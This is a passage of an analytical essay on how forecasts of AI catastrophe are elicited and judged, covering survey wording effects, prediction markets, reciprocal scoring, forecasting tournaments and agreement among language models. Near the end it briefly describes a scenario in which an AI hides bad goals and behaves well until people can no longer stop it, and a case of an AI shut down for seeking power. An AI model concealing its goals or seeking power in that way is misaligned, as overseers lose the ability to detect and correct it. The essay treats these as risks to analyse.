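Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause the catastrophe, so the second row should not be higher than the first. It was also higher in 2022, with a mean of 20.5% against 15.7%. This looks like a conjunction error between groups, in which mentioning loss of control seems to raise the estimate as the motive did in the murder story. The gap in means is small, but chance alone would rarely produce one this large in groups of this size.

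The deadline made surprisingly little difference. Either most respondents expect any such catastrophe to happen within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline at the end of the question.

The same researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes on the five-step scale a mean probability of 9%, compared with 16.2% on the direct question. A pull toward equal shares, which are 20% for each of five steps and 50% for a yes-or-no event, would be enough to produce that gap if it had 24% weight. But both medians were 5%, so a uniform pull on every respondent can't explain the gap. The direct question also names disempowerment, while the scale gives only extinction as an example, so unpacking may have contributed.

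AI Impacts believes the variants support its main result. Thousands of researchers answered four differently worded questions, and every median was at least 5%. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a single odd phrase created the concern, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to know whether the figure is 5% or 10%, a difference that could double the value of a safety measure.

Wording has had a much larger effect on dates. In 2023, the forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a question about every *task*, and 2116 for full automation of labour, a question about every *occupation*. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, the two milestones should arrive at about the same time, yet the forecasts were more than sixty years apart in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

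Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions produced different forecasts. They note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected machines to take over last. Thinking of a difficult case may have led them to forecast a later date. Some may also have counted adoption despite being told not to, or thought of physical work only when they read about occupations.

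Even for HLMI alone, the form of the answer mattered. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The others gave the chance that it would exist after a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second, or about 2040 and about 2057. AI Impacts had assigned people to the two groups at random, yet one group seems to expect HLMI well before 2050 and the other doesn't. Grace and colleagues give both methods equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate.

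Comparisons over time are safer, as long as the wording stays the same. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the change of method cannot explain the shift to earlier dates.

A question can change in several ways at once when other researchers borrow it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put AI Impacts' direct question to the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares. They added the assumption that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" and offered seven ranges instead of a blank space. Before the talk, the median answer of the 89 people who completed both surveys fell in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers.

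Kestin and Soares list the new clause and the ranges among the possible reasons, along with an audience that had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. The ranges may be partly responsible. Only one of the seven lies below 5%, and their midpoints average 50%, so people who ticked boxes at random would appear to expect even odds of disaster. The audience's mean was 50.5%. That doesn't prove they answered at random, and the choice of audience may well matter most, but these causes can't be separated because the survey had only one version.

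### One in twenty or one in 15 million

The most extreme result comes from a test the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. According to Yarrow Bouchard's forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%, or 1 in 20. Others, who gave it as "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare events, had a median of 1 in 15 million.

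The second group's median makes human extinction fifty times less likely than dying from a lightning strike, which was one of the examples, with a chance of 1 in 300,000. Probably few people had this comparison in mind and meant it, but it is also unclear how many of those who wrote 5% had compared it with anything. The test changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more.

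The respondents in this test were college graduates, and Grace and colleagues suspect that the effect would be smaller among AI researchers because of their quantitative training. AI Impacts gives other reasons to doubt that its respondents write 5% when they mean almost nothing. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1. Many researchers gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they too meant tiny probabilities. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI, and have probably come across other examples of rare dangers, give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. AI Impacts also knows of only one experiment that found such a huge gap, and notes that the lower answers are not necessarily more reliable.

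The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks because the graduates who used the percentage format gave a median of 5%, though it is unclear what they meant by it. The evidence from researchers who have thought more about the subject is stronger. Running the lightning test on AI researchers would provide better evidence still.

### A slow scenario that was already fast

Bouchard's main complaint was about LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated panel survey. One of its first questions gave panellists only three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. They forecast what share of the panel would choose each one as "best matching" the actual state of AI.

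In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It also writes short songs that listeners rate as highly as those from a major record label, and household robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes. Bouchard thought this was close to artificial general intelligence and much too ambitious for the slowest option. She would have made the slowest scenario one of stagnant or modest progress. She argued that without a slower option, the form could push respondents towards predicting faster progress.

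One LEAP report author replied that "best matching" already covered such a future, because the slow scenario would still be the nearest of the three if AI stagnated. The author added that the question was kept short at the expense of completeness, and that other questions, including the one on the Technological Richter Scale, covered a wider range. Some panellists had complained that the slow scenario described what AI could already do.

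People evidently read the same description very differently. The scenario also combines abilities that may arrive years apart. Since METR's three-hour result for Mythos, the software part has looked less ambitious than it did to Bouchard. But she cites a Metaculus forecast of mid-2032 for the household robots, which is later than the scenario's deadline.

Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to the institute, used the results to defend the question. The average expert gave slow progress only a 28% probability and rapid progress 23%. He argued that respondents would have given the slow scenario a much higher probability if they had thought it set a very high bar. He also expected a strong framing effect to make these answers conflict with others in the survey.

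Bouchard replied that a figure of 95% could equally have been used in the defence, as proof that respondents had seen past the framing. She compared the argument to judging a drug from a trial without a control group. She is right, because answers to one version of a question cannot show how people would have answered another. But her objection does not show that the bias was large, and Tereick's suggestion of comparing answers across questions is a sensible partial test. He later agreed that an option for progress slower than all three scenarios might have helped.

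She had a simpler point about how the institute presented the results. The report and a forum post dropped "best matching" and gave the 23% as the chance of a world in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. But the rapid answer also covers worlds that fall well short of this description, as long as they are closer to it than to the moderate one. A reader would therefore take a percentage for the whole class of worlds as the probability of the one described. The report's author accepted this and promised to restore the phrase. The institute later reworded the result again to correct a separate confusion between votes and probabilities.

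### Asking in more than one way

The surest way to measure a wording effect is to randomly assign people different versions of a question. The groups are then alike on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the question. AI Impacts could do this in 2023 because it had thousands of respondents. Splitting a panel of a few hundred experts gives noisier results, but LEAP's author said the institute was still building framing tests into the survey.

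Asking the same question with different numbers of classes makes it possible to estimate the bias and correct for it. In the earlier illustration, the stated chance of extinction was 18.5% with two classes and 9.5% with five. The equal share falls by 30 points, from 50% to 20%, and the answer falls by 9, so the weight on the equal share must be 9/30, or 30%. Removing its contribution from the second answer gives (9.5 − 0.3 × 20)/0.7 = 5%, the real belief. The correction would be less exact with actual answers, because the weight differs between people and changing the number of classes usually changes their wording too. Even so, a survey that used two or three sets of classes could report a corrected range next to the raw figures.

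Spectra such as the five worlds also need an "other" class for mixtures and unlisted futures. The answers from the doctors at Stanford show that people may still give this class too little probability. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend splitting up broad categories and comparing possibilities that are about equally specific. If a form names three kinds of catastrophe, it should also name several kinds of good future and some examples of "other", such as a world war that halts AI research.

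To guard against the conjunction fallacy, a survey can first ask for the probability of the whole class of outcomes, then for the share of it that the detailed story covers. In ordinary problems, people also make far fewer conjunction errors when asked for counts, such as how many of 100 men have had a heart attack and how many of the 100 have had one and are over 55. For AI, people would have to imagine 100 versions of 2050, and nobody has shown that this works as well.

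These additions make a survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. LEAP's designers tried a version of the scenario question that first asked what AI could already do, but they left that part out to keep the survey short. The answers might have shown why some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived while Bouchard thought it was remote.

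## Can a forecast about 2050 be tested before 2050?

Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 until 2050. A weather forecaster, by contrast, finds out the next day whether it rained, and a few hundred such days expose a bad method. Scores like these would also show which wording of a survey question gets the most accurate answers. Since forecasters don't yet have scores for 2050, they have looked for something else to check their forecasts against. Market prices are the obvious candidate, because people who bet have a reason to correct one another's mistakes.

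### The five worlds on three pages

Two markets on Manifold offer the same five worlds as the Metaculus question, and both run to 2150. One is the copy that the site's moderators will judge. The other, *Which AI future will we get?*, will be judged by its creator.

| World | Metaculus, mid-2025 | Manifold, judged by moderators, April 2025 | Manifold, judged by moderators, December 2025 | Manifold, judged by its creator, May 2025 |
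|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 30% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 7% | 30% |

In spring 2025, a bet on extinction cost four times as much on one Manifold market as on the other. The Manifold markets concern outcomes by 2150, while the Metaculus forecast concerns outcomes by 2050. If humanity dies out by 2050, it will still be extinct in 2150, so Paperclipalypse, the extinction outcome, should be rated at least as likely on Manifold as on Metaculus. On the moderators' Manifold market, it was rated less than half as likely as on Metaculus.

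Different rules for choosing the winner could explain some of this. In one market, the moderators will give their opinion. The creator of the other promises to try his best, to choose the nearest world if none fits, and perhaps to pay out on a mixture in borderline cases. This handles gaps and overlaps among the five worlds better than Metaculus's form does. But he also plans to be guided by the market's own probabilities, unless he thinks they are mistaken or manipulated. Traders who expect Futurama to be the favourite in 2150 therefore have a reason to buy it now, whatever they think the world will be like. The creator admits that his market is "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market".

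The judge may also be coerced. One commenter predicted that after an AI-Dystopia, the judge would be forced to resolve the market as Singularia.

The prices also move a lot when few people trade. On the creator's market, Paperclipalypse stood at 22% in September 2024, with 44 traders, and at 16% in January 2025, with 51. By the time the market had 55 traders, Paperclipalypse had fallen to 9% and AI-Fizzle had dropped from 20% to 0.7%. In May, with 69 traders, Paperclipalypse was at 30%. Because so few people joined over this period, such large swings probably reflect a handful of trades more than news about AI.

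Metaculus has more participants, but its figures have changed too. When 195 people had answered, AI-Fizzle was at 29.5% and Paperclipalypse at 7.7%. After another 35 people joined, AI-Fizzle fell to 11.8% and Paperclipalypse rose to 16.5%. Some forecasters may have changed their minds as AI improved, or the newcomers may have been more worried than the earlier participants.

A week after the question opened, the blogger Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) compared it with another Metaculus question, on human extinction by 2100. Paperclipalypse was at 11% and extinction by 2100 at 1.5%. This was a clearer sign of trouble, because Paperclipalypse seems to require extinction fifty years earlier and so should be no more likely. Alexander guessed that different people had answered the two questions. In an ordinary market, traders would profit from such a contradiction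 until their trades removed it.

### Why nobody corrects the price

A market could offer a share that pays $1 if humanity dies out. A trader who thinks extinction is 40% likely should still pay almost nothing for it, because she would not be alive to collect the dollar. A bet against extinction pays whenever traders survive. If traders cared only about the payout, the market would therefore price extinction near zero, whatever they believed.

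Traders can still profit from betting "yes" if the perceived probability rises, as one Manifold user pointed out when another asked on the moderators' market what the point of such a bet was. A trader can buy at 7%, sell at 15% and spend the profit before any catastrophe happens. But this is a bet that other traders will become more worried, and it can make money even if the danger isn't real.

The other problem is the long wait for payment. At 5% annual interest, a dollar paid in 2150 is worth about a quarter of a cent today, and a dollar paid in 2050 about 32 cents. On the creator's market in May 2025, a bet against Paperclipalypse cost 70 cents for each dollar it would pay in 2150. The 43% profit looks certain to anyone who expects to collect only if humanity survives, but over 125 years it comes to about 0.3% a year. A trader could also have bought "yes" for 7 cents on a duplicate market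 and "no" for 70 cents on the creator's, for a return of about 0.2% a year. Someone did point out the duplicate and the possible arbitrage.

Extinction thus gives traders a reason to push the price down, but the wait discourages them from doing so. The price can stay where the last enthusiastic buyer left it, which would explain how 7% and 30% could coexist.

A reader of Alexander's post suggested letting people bet play money from their future allowances, so that a $100 bet in 2050 would tie up only $10 today. Another reader replied that no exchange rate could work for Paperclipalypse, because nothing paid out in that world could be worth as much to him as $50 is now. A third, apparently speaking for Metaculus, pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that Metaculus has no betting. Its forecasters earn scores and medals, and Metaculus asks them to give their true beliefs where extinction biases the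 incentives.

Scores have the same flaw as money for forecasters who care about them, because they too matter only to survivors. These forecasters can maximise their expected score by putting zero on extinction and scaling up everything else. Someone who agreed with the mid-2025 figures would divide the other four by 0.835, which raises Futurama from 27.1% to 32.5% and AI-Dystopia from 24.7% to 29.6%. The 16.5% on Paperclipalypse suggests that most people on Metaculus don't do this. They seem to be answering honestly, in which case something other than the score makes them careful.

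### Asking what people will say

A question about opinion avoids both problems, because it resolves soon and people will be alive when it does. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, for example, resolves yes if the median researcher in the next AI Impacts survey gives more than a 5% probability to the worst step of the five-step scale. In May 2026, traders put the chance of that at 69%. Traders who understand AI researchers can forecast this correctly even if they know nothing about extinction.

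The Forecasting Research Institute used the same idea in LEAP, its expert panel, for the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Respondents estimated what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030, and the average expert's estimate was 23%. The institute's report originally described this figure incorrectly as the chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario, and a footnote described it as the probability that panellists would choose that scenario.

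These three quantities can differ even for a forecaster who makes no mistakes, as titotal, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think that the panel would recognise it 90% of the time but would wrongly report it 20% of the time if progress were slower. The chance that the panel will pick "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%. Even if the panel is unbiased, with a 10% chance of error either way, the chance is 28%. The possibility of error raises a low probability because slower progress is more likely than rapid progress, which gives the panel more opportunity to report rapid progress wrongly than to miss it.

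The percentage of panellists an expert should predict will choose "rapid" can differ from the chance she gives to rapid progress. In titotal's example she puts that chance at 23%, and 49 of the panel's 57 members would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 11 if it were not. (The post has 13 in one place, but its results follow from 11.) Her best answer depends on how the organisers will score her. If they penalise the squared error, she should give the average of the two cases weighted by their chances, which is 20 members or 35%. If they penalise the absolute error, she should give the number for the likelier case, which is 11 members or about 20%. LEAP uses squared error, so she should answer 35%.

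Working backwards from the published figure to the experts' beliefs is even harder, because the result depends on how they answered. If every expert shared these assumptions about the panel and did the arithmetic, an answer of 23% would mean that 13 of the 57 members would choose "rapid". That is only two more than would choose it in a slower world, so the experts would be giving rapid progress about a 5% chance. If they had ignored all this and written down their own belief, that chance would be 23%.

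Many probably did the latter. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the three scenarios, and it didn't end with a reminder of what people were estimating. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said that he had misread it. titotal thinks the result should therefore always carry a caveat, because nobody knows which question each person answered.

The institute corrected the wording in three places, and the report now gives 23% as the expected share of LEAP panellists. Its researchers defended the design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, gave the example of a stubborn expert called Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say separates his view from the panel's, and the institute can reward him for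 predicting their answers correctly.

That works for Bob, but titotal replied that a single answer can't separate the two in general. An expert who says 50% may think that rapid progress has an even chance and that the panel will recognise it unanimously. Another who says 50% may think that the panellists will choose at random whatever happens, so the two experts could have very different beliefs about AI.

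Karger also argued that the error had no large effect on the report, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this but pointed out that only a handful of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general. The proposed fix is to ask experts how likely each scenario is, which one the panel will choose most often, and what share of the panel would agree with them if a given scenario came true. The institute could score the answers about the panel and use them to interpret the answer about likelihood.

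A panel judging a forecast about 2050 would have to last about 25 years. In that time its members would retire and their standards would change, including what they count as a "fizzle".

### Scoring forecasters on one another

Organisers who don't want to wait for a later panel can score people against other forecasters immediately. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes this for questions that will never have an answer, or not for a very long time. The organisers divide forecasters into teams and ask each person for a probability. Each team earns more the closer its median answer is to another team's.

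The hope is that teams who cannot talk to each other will look for an answer the others are likely to reach. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the rest to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. Using team medians helps because individual errors partly cancel out, and a clever forecaster has more reason to expect the other team to get close to the truth.

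Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on questions that did have answers. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, they randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups for ten forecasting tasks. They scored one group against the true outcomes and another against superforecasters' forecasts, and gave a control group neither kind of score. Both scored groups were more accurate than the control group. The group scored against superforecasters was slightly less accurate than the group scored against true outcomes, but chance could explain the difference. These two groups also spent about the same amount of time on the questions and consulted about the same number of sources.

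This is good evidence that people work hard when they expect to be compared with skilled forecasters. It is weaker evidence for the method Karger and colleagues describe, because the participants predicted the answers of superforecasters rather than those of a team like their own. They may have assumed that superforecasters would be nearly right, so the best way to match them was to find the truth. Two teams that both know little about 2050 would not have that reason to look for the truth.

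In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of experienced forecasters how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent, and scored each team against the other. The two teams' medians were fairly close to each other, though they varied greatly from policy to policy. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy a government didn't adopt, so the agreement could mean that both teams were right or that they had read the same articles.

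Another difficulty is that the method can reward forecasters for withholding private knowledge. Suppose an engineer has seen an unreleased AI system do something alarming and now thinks a catastrophe by 2050 is 20% likely. If she expects the other team to say 5%, she scores better by writing 5%.

Forecasters might also learn to agree on an easy answer instead of reporting what they believe. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a 2014 experiment on a related method, in which online workers played many rounds of a simple game that paid them for matching reports. They soon settled on false reports that paid better, and were less truthful than workers paid a flat fee. That game was unusually easy to exploit, and forecasting teams are harder to coordinate. Still, if both teams write 3%, they get a perfect score whether the real chance is 0.1% or 40%.

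In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and Tetlock, with Pavel Atanasov, want to use reciprocal scores alongside ordinary accuracy scores. They argue that better forecasts would be worth having even if the gains were modest and reached only one to five years ahead.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring on a large scale in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. On questions about years after 2030, they earned rewards for predicting what the superforecasters and experts would say. Rose Hadshar wrote a summary of the AI results with the institute. The table gives the median forecasts for 2050, including those of the 20% of forecasters with the best reciprocal scores.

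| Group | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2050 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.73% | 0.03% |
| AI experts | 5% | 1.1% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 0.46% | 0.002% |
| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores | 0.5% | 0.08% |

The Metaculus figure of 16.5% for Paperclipalypse is 550 times the superforecasters' median for near-extinction by the same year and 15 times the AI experts' figure.

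In both groups, the people who were best at predicting others saw less danger. This does not show that the lower forecasts are better. Superforecasters got higher reciprocal scores only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and both groups did about equally well at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasting with one another, so they may know each other's habits. The result for AI experts also rests on only five top scorers.

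Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also report that neither side in the tournament persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, despite rewards for good arguments. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of an embarrassing score is distant.

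Waiting until 2050 would not settle the argument either, because near-extinction would leave nobody to compare the forecasts, and survival would barely favour one over the other. A forecaster who gave near-extinction a 0.03% chance gave survival a 99.97% chance, and one who gave near-extinction a 1.1% chance gave survival 98.9%. If humanity survives, the odds in favour of the first forecaster improve by a factor of 99.97/98.9, or about 1%.

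### Can a good record on short questions help?

The tournament included questions about the near future so that the Forecasting Research Institute could later check whether the more accurate forecasters were more worried about 2100 or less worried. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Members of the public did much worse.

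On AI, both groups had expected too little. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

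These four results are close to being one result, since faster progress than expected would raise all four scores together. A single row favours the experts by only about 2 to 1 to 4 to 1. Multiplying each column would favour them by about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some other subjects. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

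Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and a survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much correcting that error would change their estimates of the danger. When respondents assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who took part, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. Superforecasters who fully accepted that they had been wrong about speed would therefore put the risk at about 1%, still far below the experts' estimate.

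Across all participants, the institute found no consistent link between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risk, with correlations close to zero. Readers therefore can't use this record to decide whether to trust the forecasters who are more worried about 2100 or those who are less worried.

It is also unclear how much skill the resolved questions required. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Among the five worlds, the no-change rule suggests AI-Fizzle, while the trend rule, applied to AI capability, suggests one of the more dramatic worlds.

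The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. The answer will provide more evidence about who understood the pace of AI, and the institute will be able to compare forecasters' accuracy over five to eight years with their views about the end of the century.

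### Choosing early signs

A forecaster's record tests a forecast about 2050 only indirectly, because it measures the person's accuracy on other questions. The alternative is to look for events before 2050 that would make a particular outcome more or less likely. The institute's method for finding them is called *conditional trees*. Forecasters propose events, estimate how likely each one is, and give the probability of the final outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't. The most useful events are those expected to change that probability most. Forecasters can then repeat the exercise for each case, assuming the event has or hasn't happened, so the questions branch like a tree.

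Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe an 18% chance if a certain sign appears and 8% if it doesn't, and gives the sign itself a 20% chance. Her overall forecast should be 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 8, or 10%. Her forecast has a 20% chance of rising by 8 points and an 80% chance of falling by 2, so the expected size of the movement is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 points. A more dramatic sign might raise her forecast from 10% to 60% but have only a 1% chance of appearing. The expected movement is then about 1 point, because the sign almost certainly won't appear, and its absence would barely change her forecast.

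A market on Manifold uses events from the institute's study. One is whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030. Another is whether somebody shuts down an AI system before 2050 because it has sought power. Anyone following the news could check the first, but someone would have to decide what counts as seeking power to settle the second.

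The institute then looked for signs that would divide worried participants from sceptics. A participant in the 2022 tournament had written on Astral Codex Ten that the tournament's format suited differences of degree but not the fundamental disagreements about AI, and that the institute had arranged a follow-up for that reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement.

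In the median pair of participants, one from each group, the two estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 22.7 percentage points apart. The institute expected one of the best signs due by 2030 to narrow this gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%. Most of the disagreement came from different expectations about later events, or from different views of what the same events would mean. There may be a stronger sign that nobody proposed, but the participants had plenty of time and good reason to look for one.

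### What the evidence so far separates

The five worlds can be treated in the same way as the two endings of *AI 2027*. Evidence that is equally likely in two worlds can't distinguish between them.

Measured progress in 2025 and 2026 is evidence against an early technical stall. In April 2023, Aaronson and Barak described AI-Fizzle as a future in which AI runs out of steam "fairly soon". Two years later, AI systems reached gold-medal level in mathematics, which most forecasters had thought very unlikely by then. In May 2026, METR's measurement for Mythos was already close to what LEAP's median expert expected for the end of the year.

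Some results fell short of expectations. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which the best score had been 72%. Some forecasters expected about 90% by the end of 2025, because scores usually climb quickly at that stage, but the best score ended up near 80%. This was not close to a stall, though one remains possible in the 2030s, perhaps because data or electricity runs short.

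AI-Fizzle could also happen for economic or political reasons, without any technical stall. A reader on Astral Codex Ten thought that economic limits often stop computing projects long before technical ones do. The same reader pointed out that a technology can fizzle and still see substantial use. Nuclear power, the essay's comparison, runs the entire US aircraft carrier fleet and supplies nearly a tenth of the world's electricity.

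High test scores are weak evidence against that kind of fizzle. A model can pass an exam years before a hospital rewrites its procedures, retrains its staff and settles who is liable for mistakes. As long as firms adopt AI slowly, its economic effect could stay limited even as the systems improve. But slow adoption doesn't show that the effect will stay small, since electricity and computers also took decades to change how factories and offices worked.

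Suppose a forecaster gives AI-Fizzle a 12% chance, split equally between a technical stall and a failure to spread. If the evidence is four times as likely without a stall as with one, the chance of a stall falls from 6% to about 1.6%, but the chance of a failure to spread rises slightly, to 6.3%. The total chance of AI-Fizzle therefore falls only to about 8%.

The evidence barely distinguishes Futurama from AI-Dystopia, because both worlds use the same technology. A better mathematics score is equally likely in either. News about ownership, surveillance law or workers' share of income would be more relevant, though it can support either outcome. For example, a government that buys a surveillance system in 2026 may lose an election over it in 2028.

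Singularia and Paperclipalypse are even harder to tell apart. Rapid progress makes both more likely, because both need AI that no longer depends on people. They differ in the AI's goals, but in the usual story of Paperclipalypse the AI behaves well until it is too strong for people to stop. A record of good behaviour is therefore only weak evidence for Singularia. It is still some evidence, because an AI with bad goals might well behave badly before it learnt to hide them.

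Bad behaviour by an AI system is also ambiguous evidence. If a company shut down a system for seeking power, the event would show that training can produce dangerous goals, but also that people can detect them and are willing to act. Two forecasters could agree on every detail of the case and revise their forecasts in opposite directions, which may partly explain why the institute's best signs closed so little of the gap.

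### Agreement among language models

Forecasts about 2050 can't yet be checked against the outcome, so people may rely on agreement among forecasters instead. The closest agreement so far is among the 241 language models that Kauk questioned in November 2026. Their answers to AI Impacts' direct question clustered around 10%, far more tightly than those of human researchers. He tested models from 33 developers, five times at each reasoning setting they offered.

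Answers from models released from March 2026 onwards were also more similar to each other than those from earlier models, but no higher on average. Of all the answers, 88% gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, and almost none gave deliberate misuse.

Agreement among 241 models on about 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people working separately, because developers train the models on much of the same text, probably including the survey. Shared sources produce shared errors, which averaging doesn't remove. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 241 would be about as reliable as the average of two independent forecasters, since 241/(1 + 240 × 0.5) is roughly 2. The true correlation is unknown and could be higher. Kauk himself writes that the answers are not independent judgements.

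Two results seem to reflect more than simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at $0.03 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text by which developers charge) to 13.2% at $16. When models reasoned at greater length, their best estimate hardly changed, but the upper end of their plausible range rose. The more capable models' higher estimates may reflect better information about what AI can do, or just more exposure to what worried people have written.

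Researchers can test language models as forecasters on questions that will be answered soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes ForecastBench, which regularly asks models about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. A good score would show that a model can forecast the coming months, but not that it can forecast 2050. The same limit applies to people, whose accuracy on short-term questions had no clear connection with their views on long-run risk.

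Kauk proposes checking whether models still produce estimates of about 10% when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If the models' estimates then varied widely, they probably agreed before because the models were copying published ones. If the estimates stayed close together, the models could still share a mistake, because they would have learnt from the same books and arguments.

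## Should scenarios carry probabilities at all?

Nobody can check a forecast about 2050 for another quarter century, so a planner might prefer scenarios without probabilities, as Kahn and Shell did. Climate scientists argued in 2001 over whether scenarios should carry probabilities, and people now make many of the same arguments about AI.

### The climate scenarios of 2000

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century, based on six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about what drives emissions. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, recall that the IPCC's report gave no likelihoods because its authors thought it impossible to assign any and considered the full range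 of scenarios the best description of the uncertainty.

Schneider (2001) argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. The IPCC (2007) summarised his and others' argument that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will do it themselves, without experts' techniques for controlling known biases.

Two months after Schneider's article, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios. According to the IPCC's summary, this side holds that so much about the climate problem is unknown or contested that probabilities assigned by experts may misrepresent the uncertainty.

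Schneider was soon proved right about the users. That same July, climate modellers gave 35 of the scenarios equal weight to produce a probability distribution for future warming, although the IPCC had never called them equally likely. With equal weights, the distribution depends on how many high-emission scenarios the set happens to include, much as survey answers depend on how many classes a form lists.

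A later scenario, RCP8.5, caused more confusion. It is the highest of four pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011, and it assumes very heavy use of coal throughout the century. Many studies and news reports called it "business as usual", so readers mistook an extreme case for a forecast of what would happen without new climate policy. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, given recent developments in the energy sector. The scenario was still useful for studying how the climate responds to strong warming.

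The history of RCP8.5 partly supports Schneider. A plain statement, wherever the pathway appeared, that it was an extreme case might have prevented most of the misreading. A percentage would have been harder to get right, because in 2011 few people foresaw how cheap solar power would become. Emissions also depend on what governments decide, so if a government wants to know how likely high emissions are before deciding whether to cut them, the answer depends partly on its own decision.

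Writers of AI scenarios have the same problem, and some have borrowed from climate research. The Centre for Future Generations says it based its scenarios partly on the IPCC's more recent socio-economic pathways, and it describes its own scenarios as not predictive.

### A choice between two policies

People who want scenarios to carry probabilities argue that a government gives some futures more weight than others whenever it chooses between policies, and that stating those weights lets other people criticise them.

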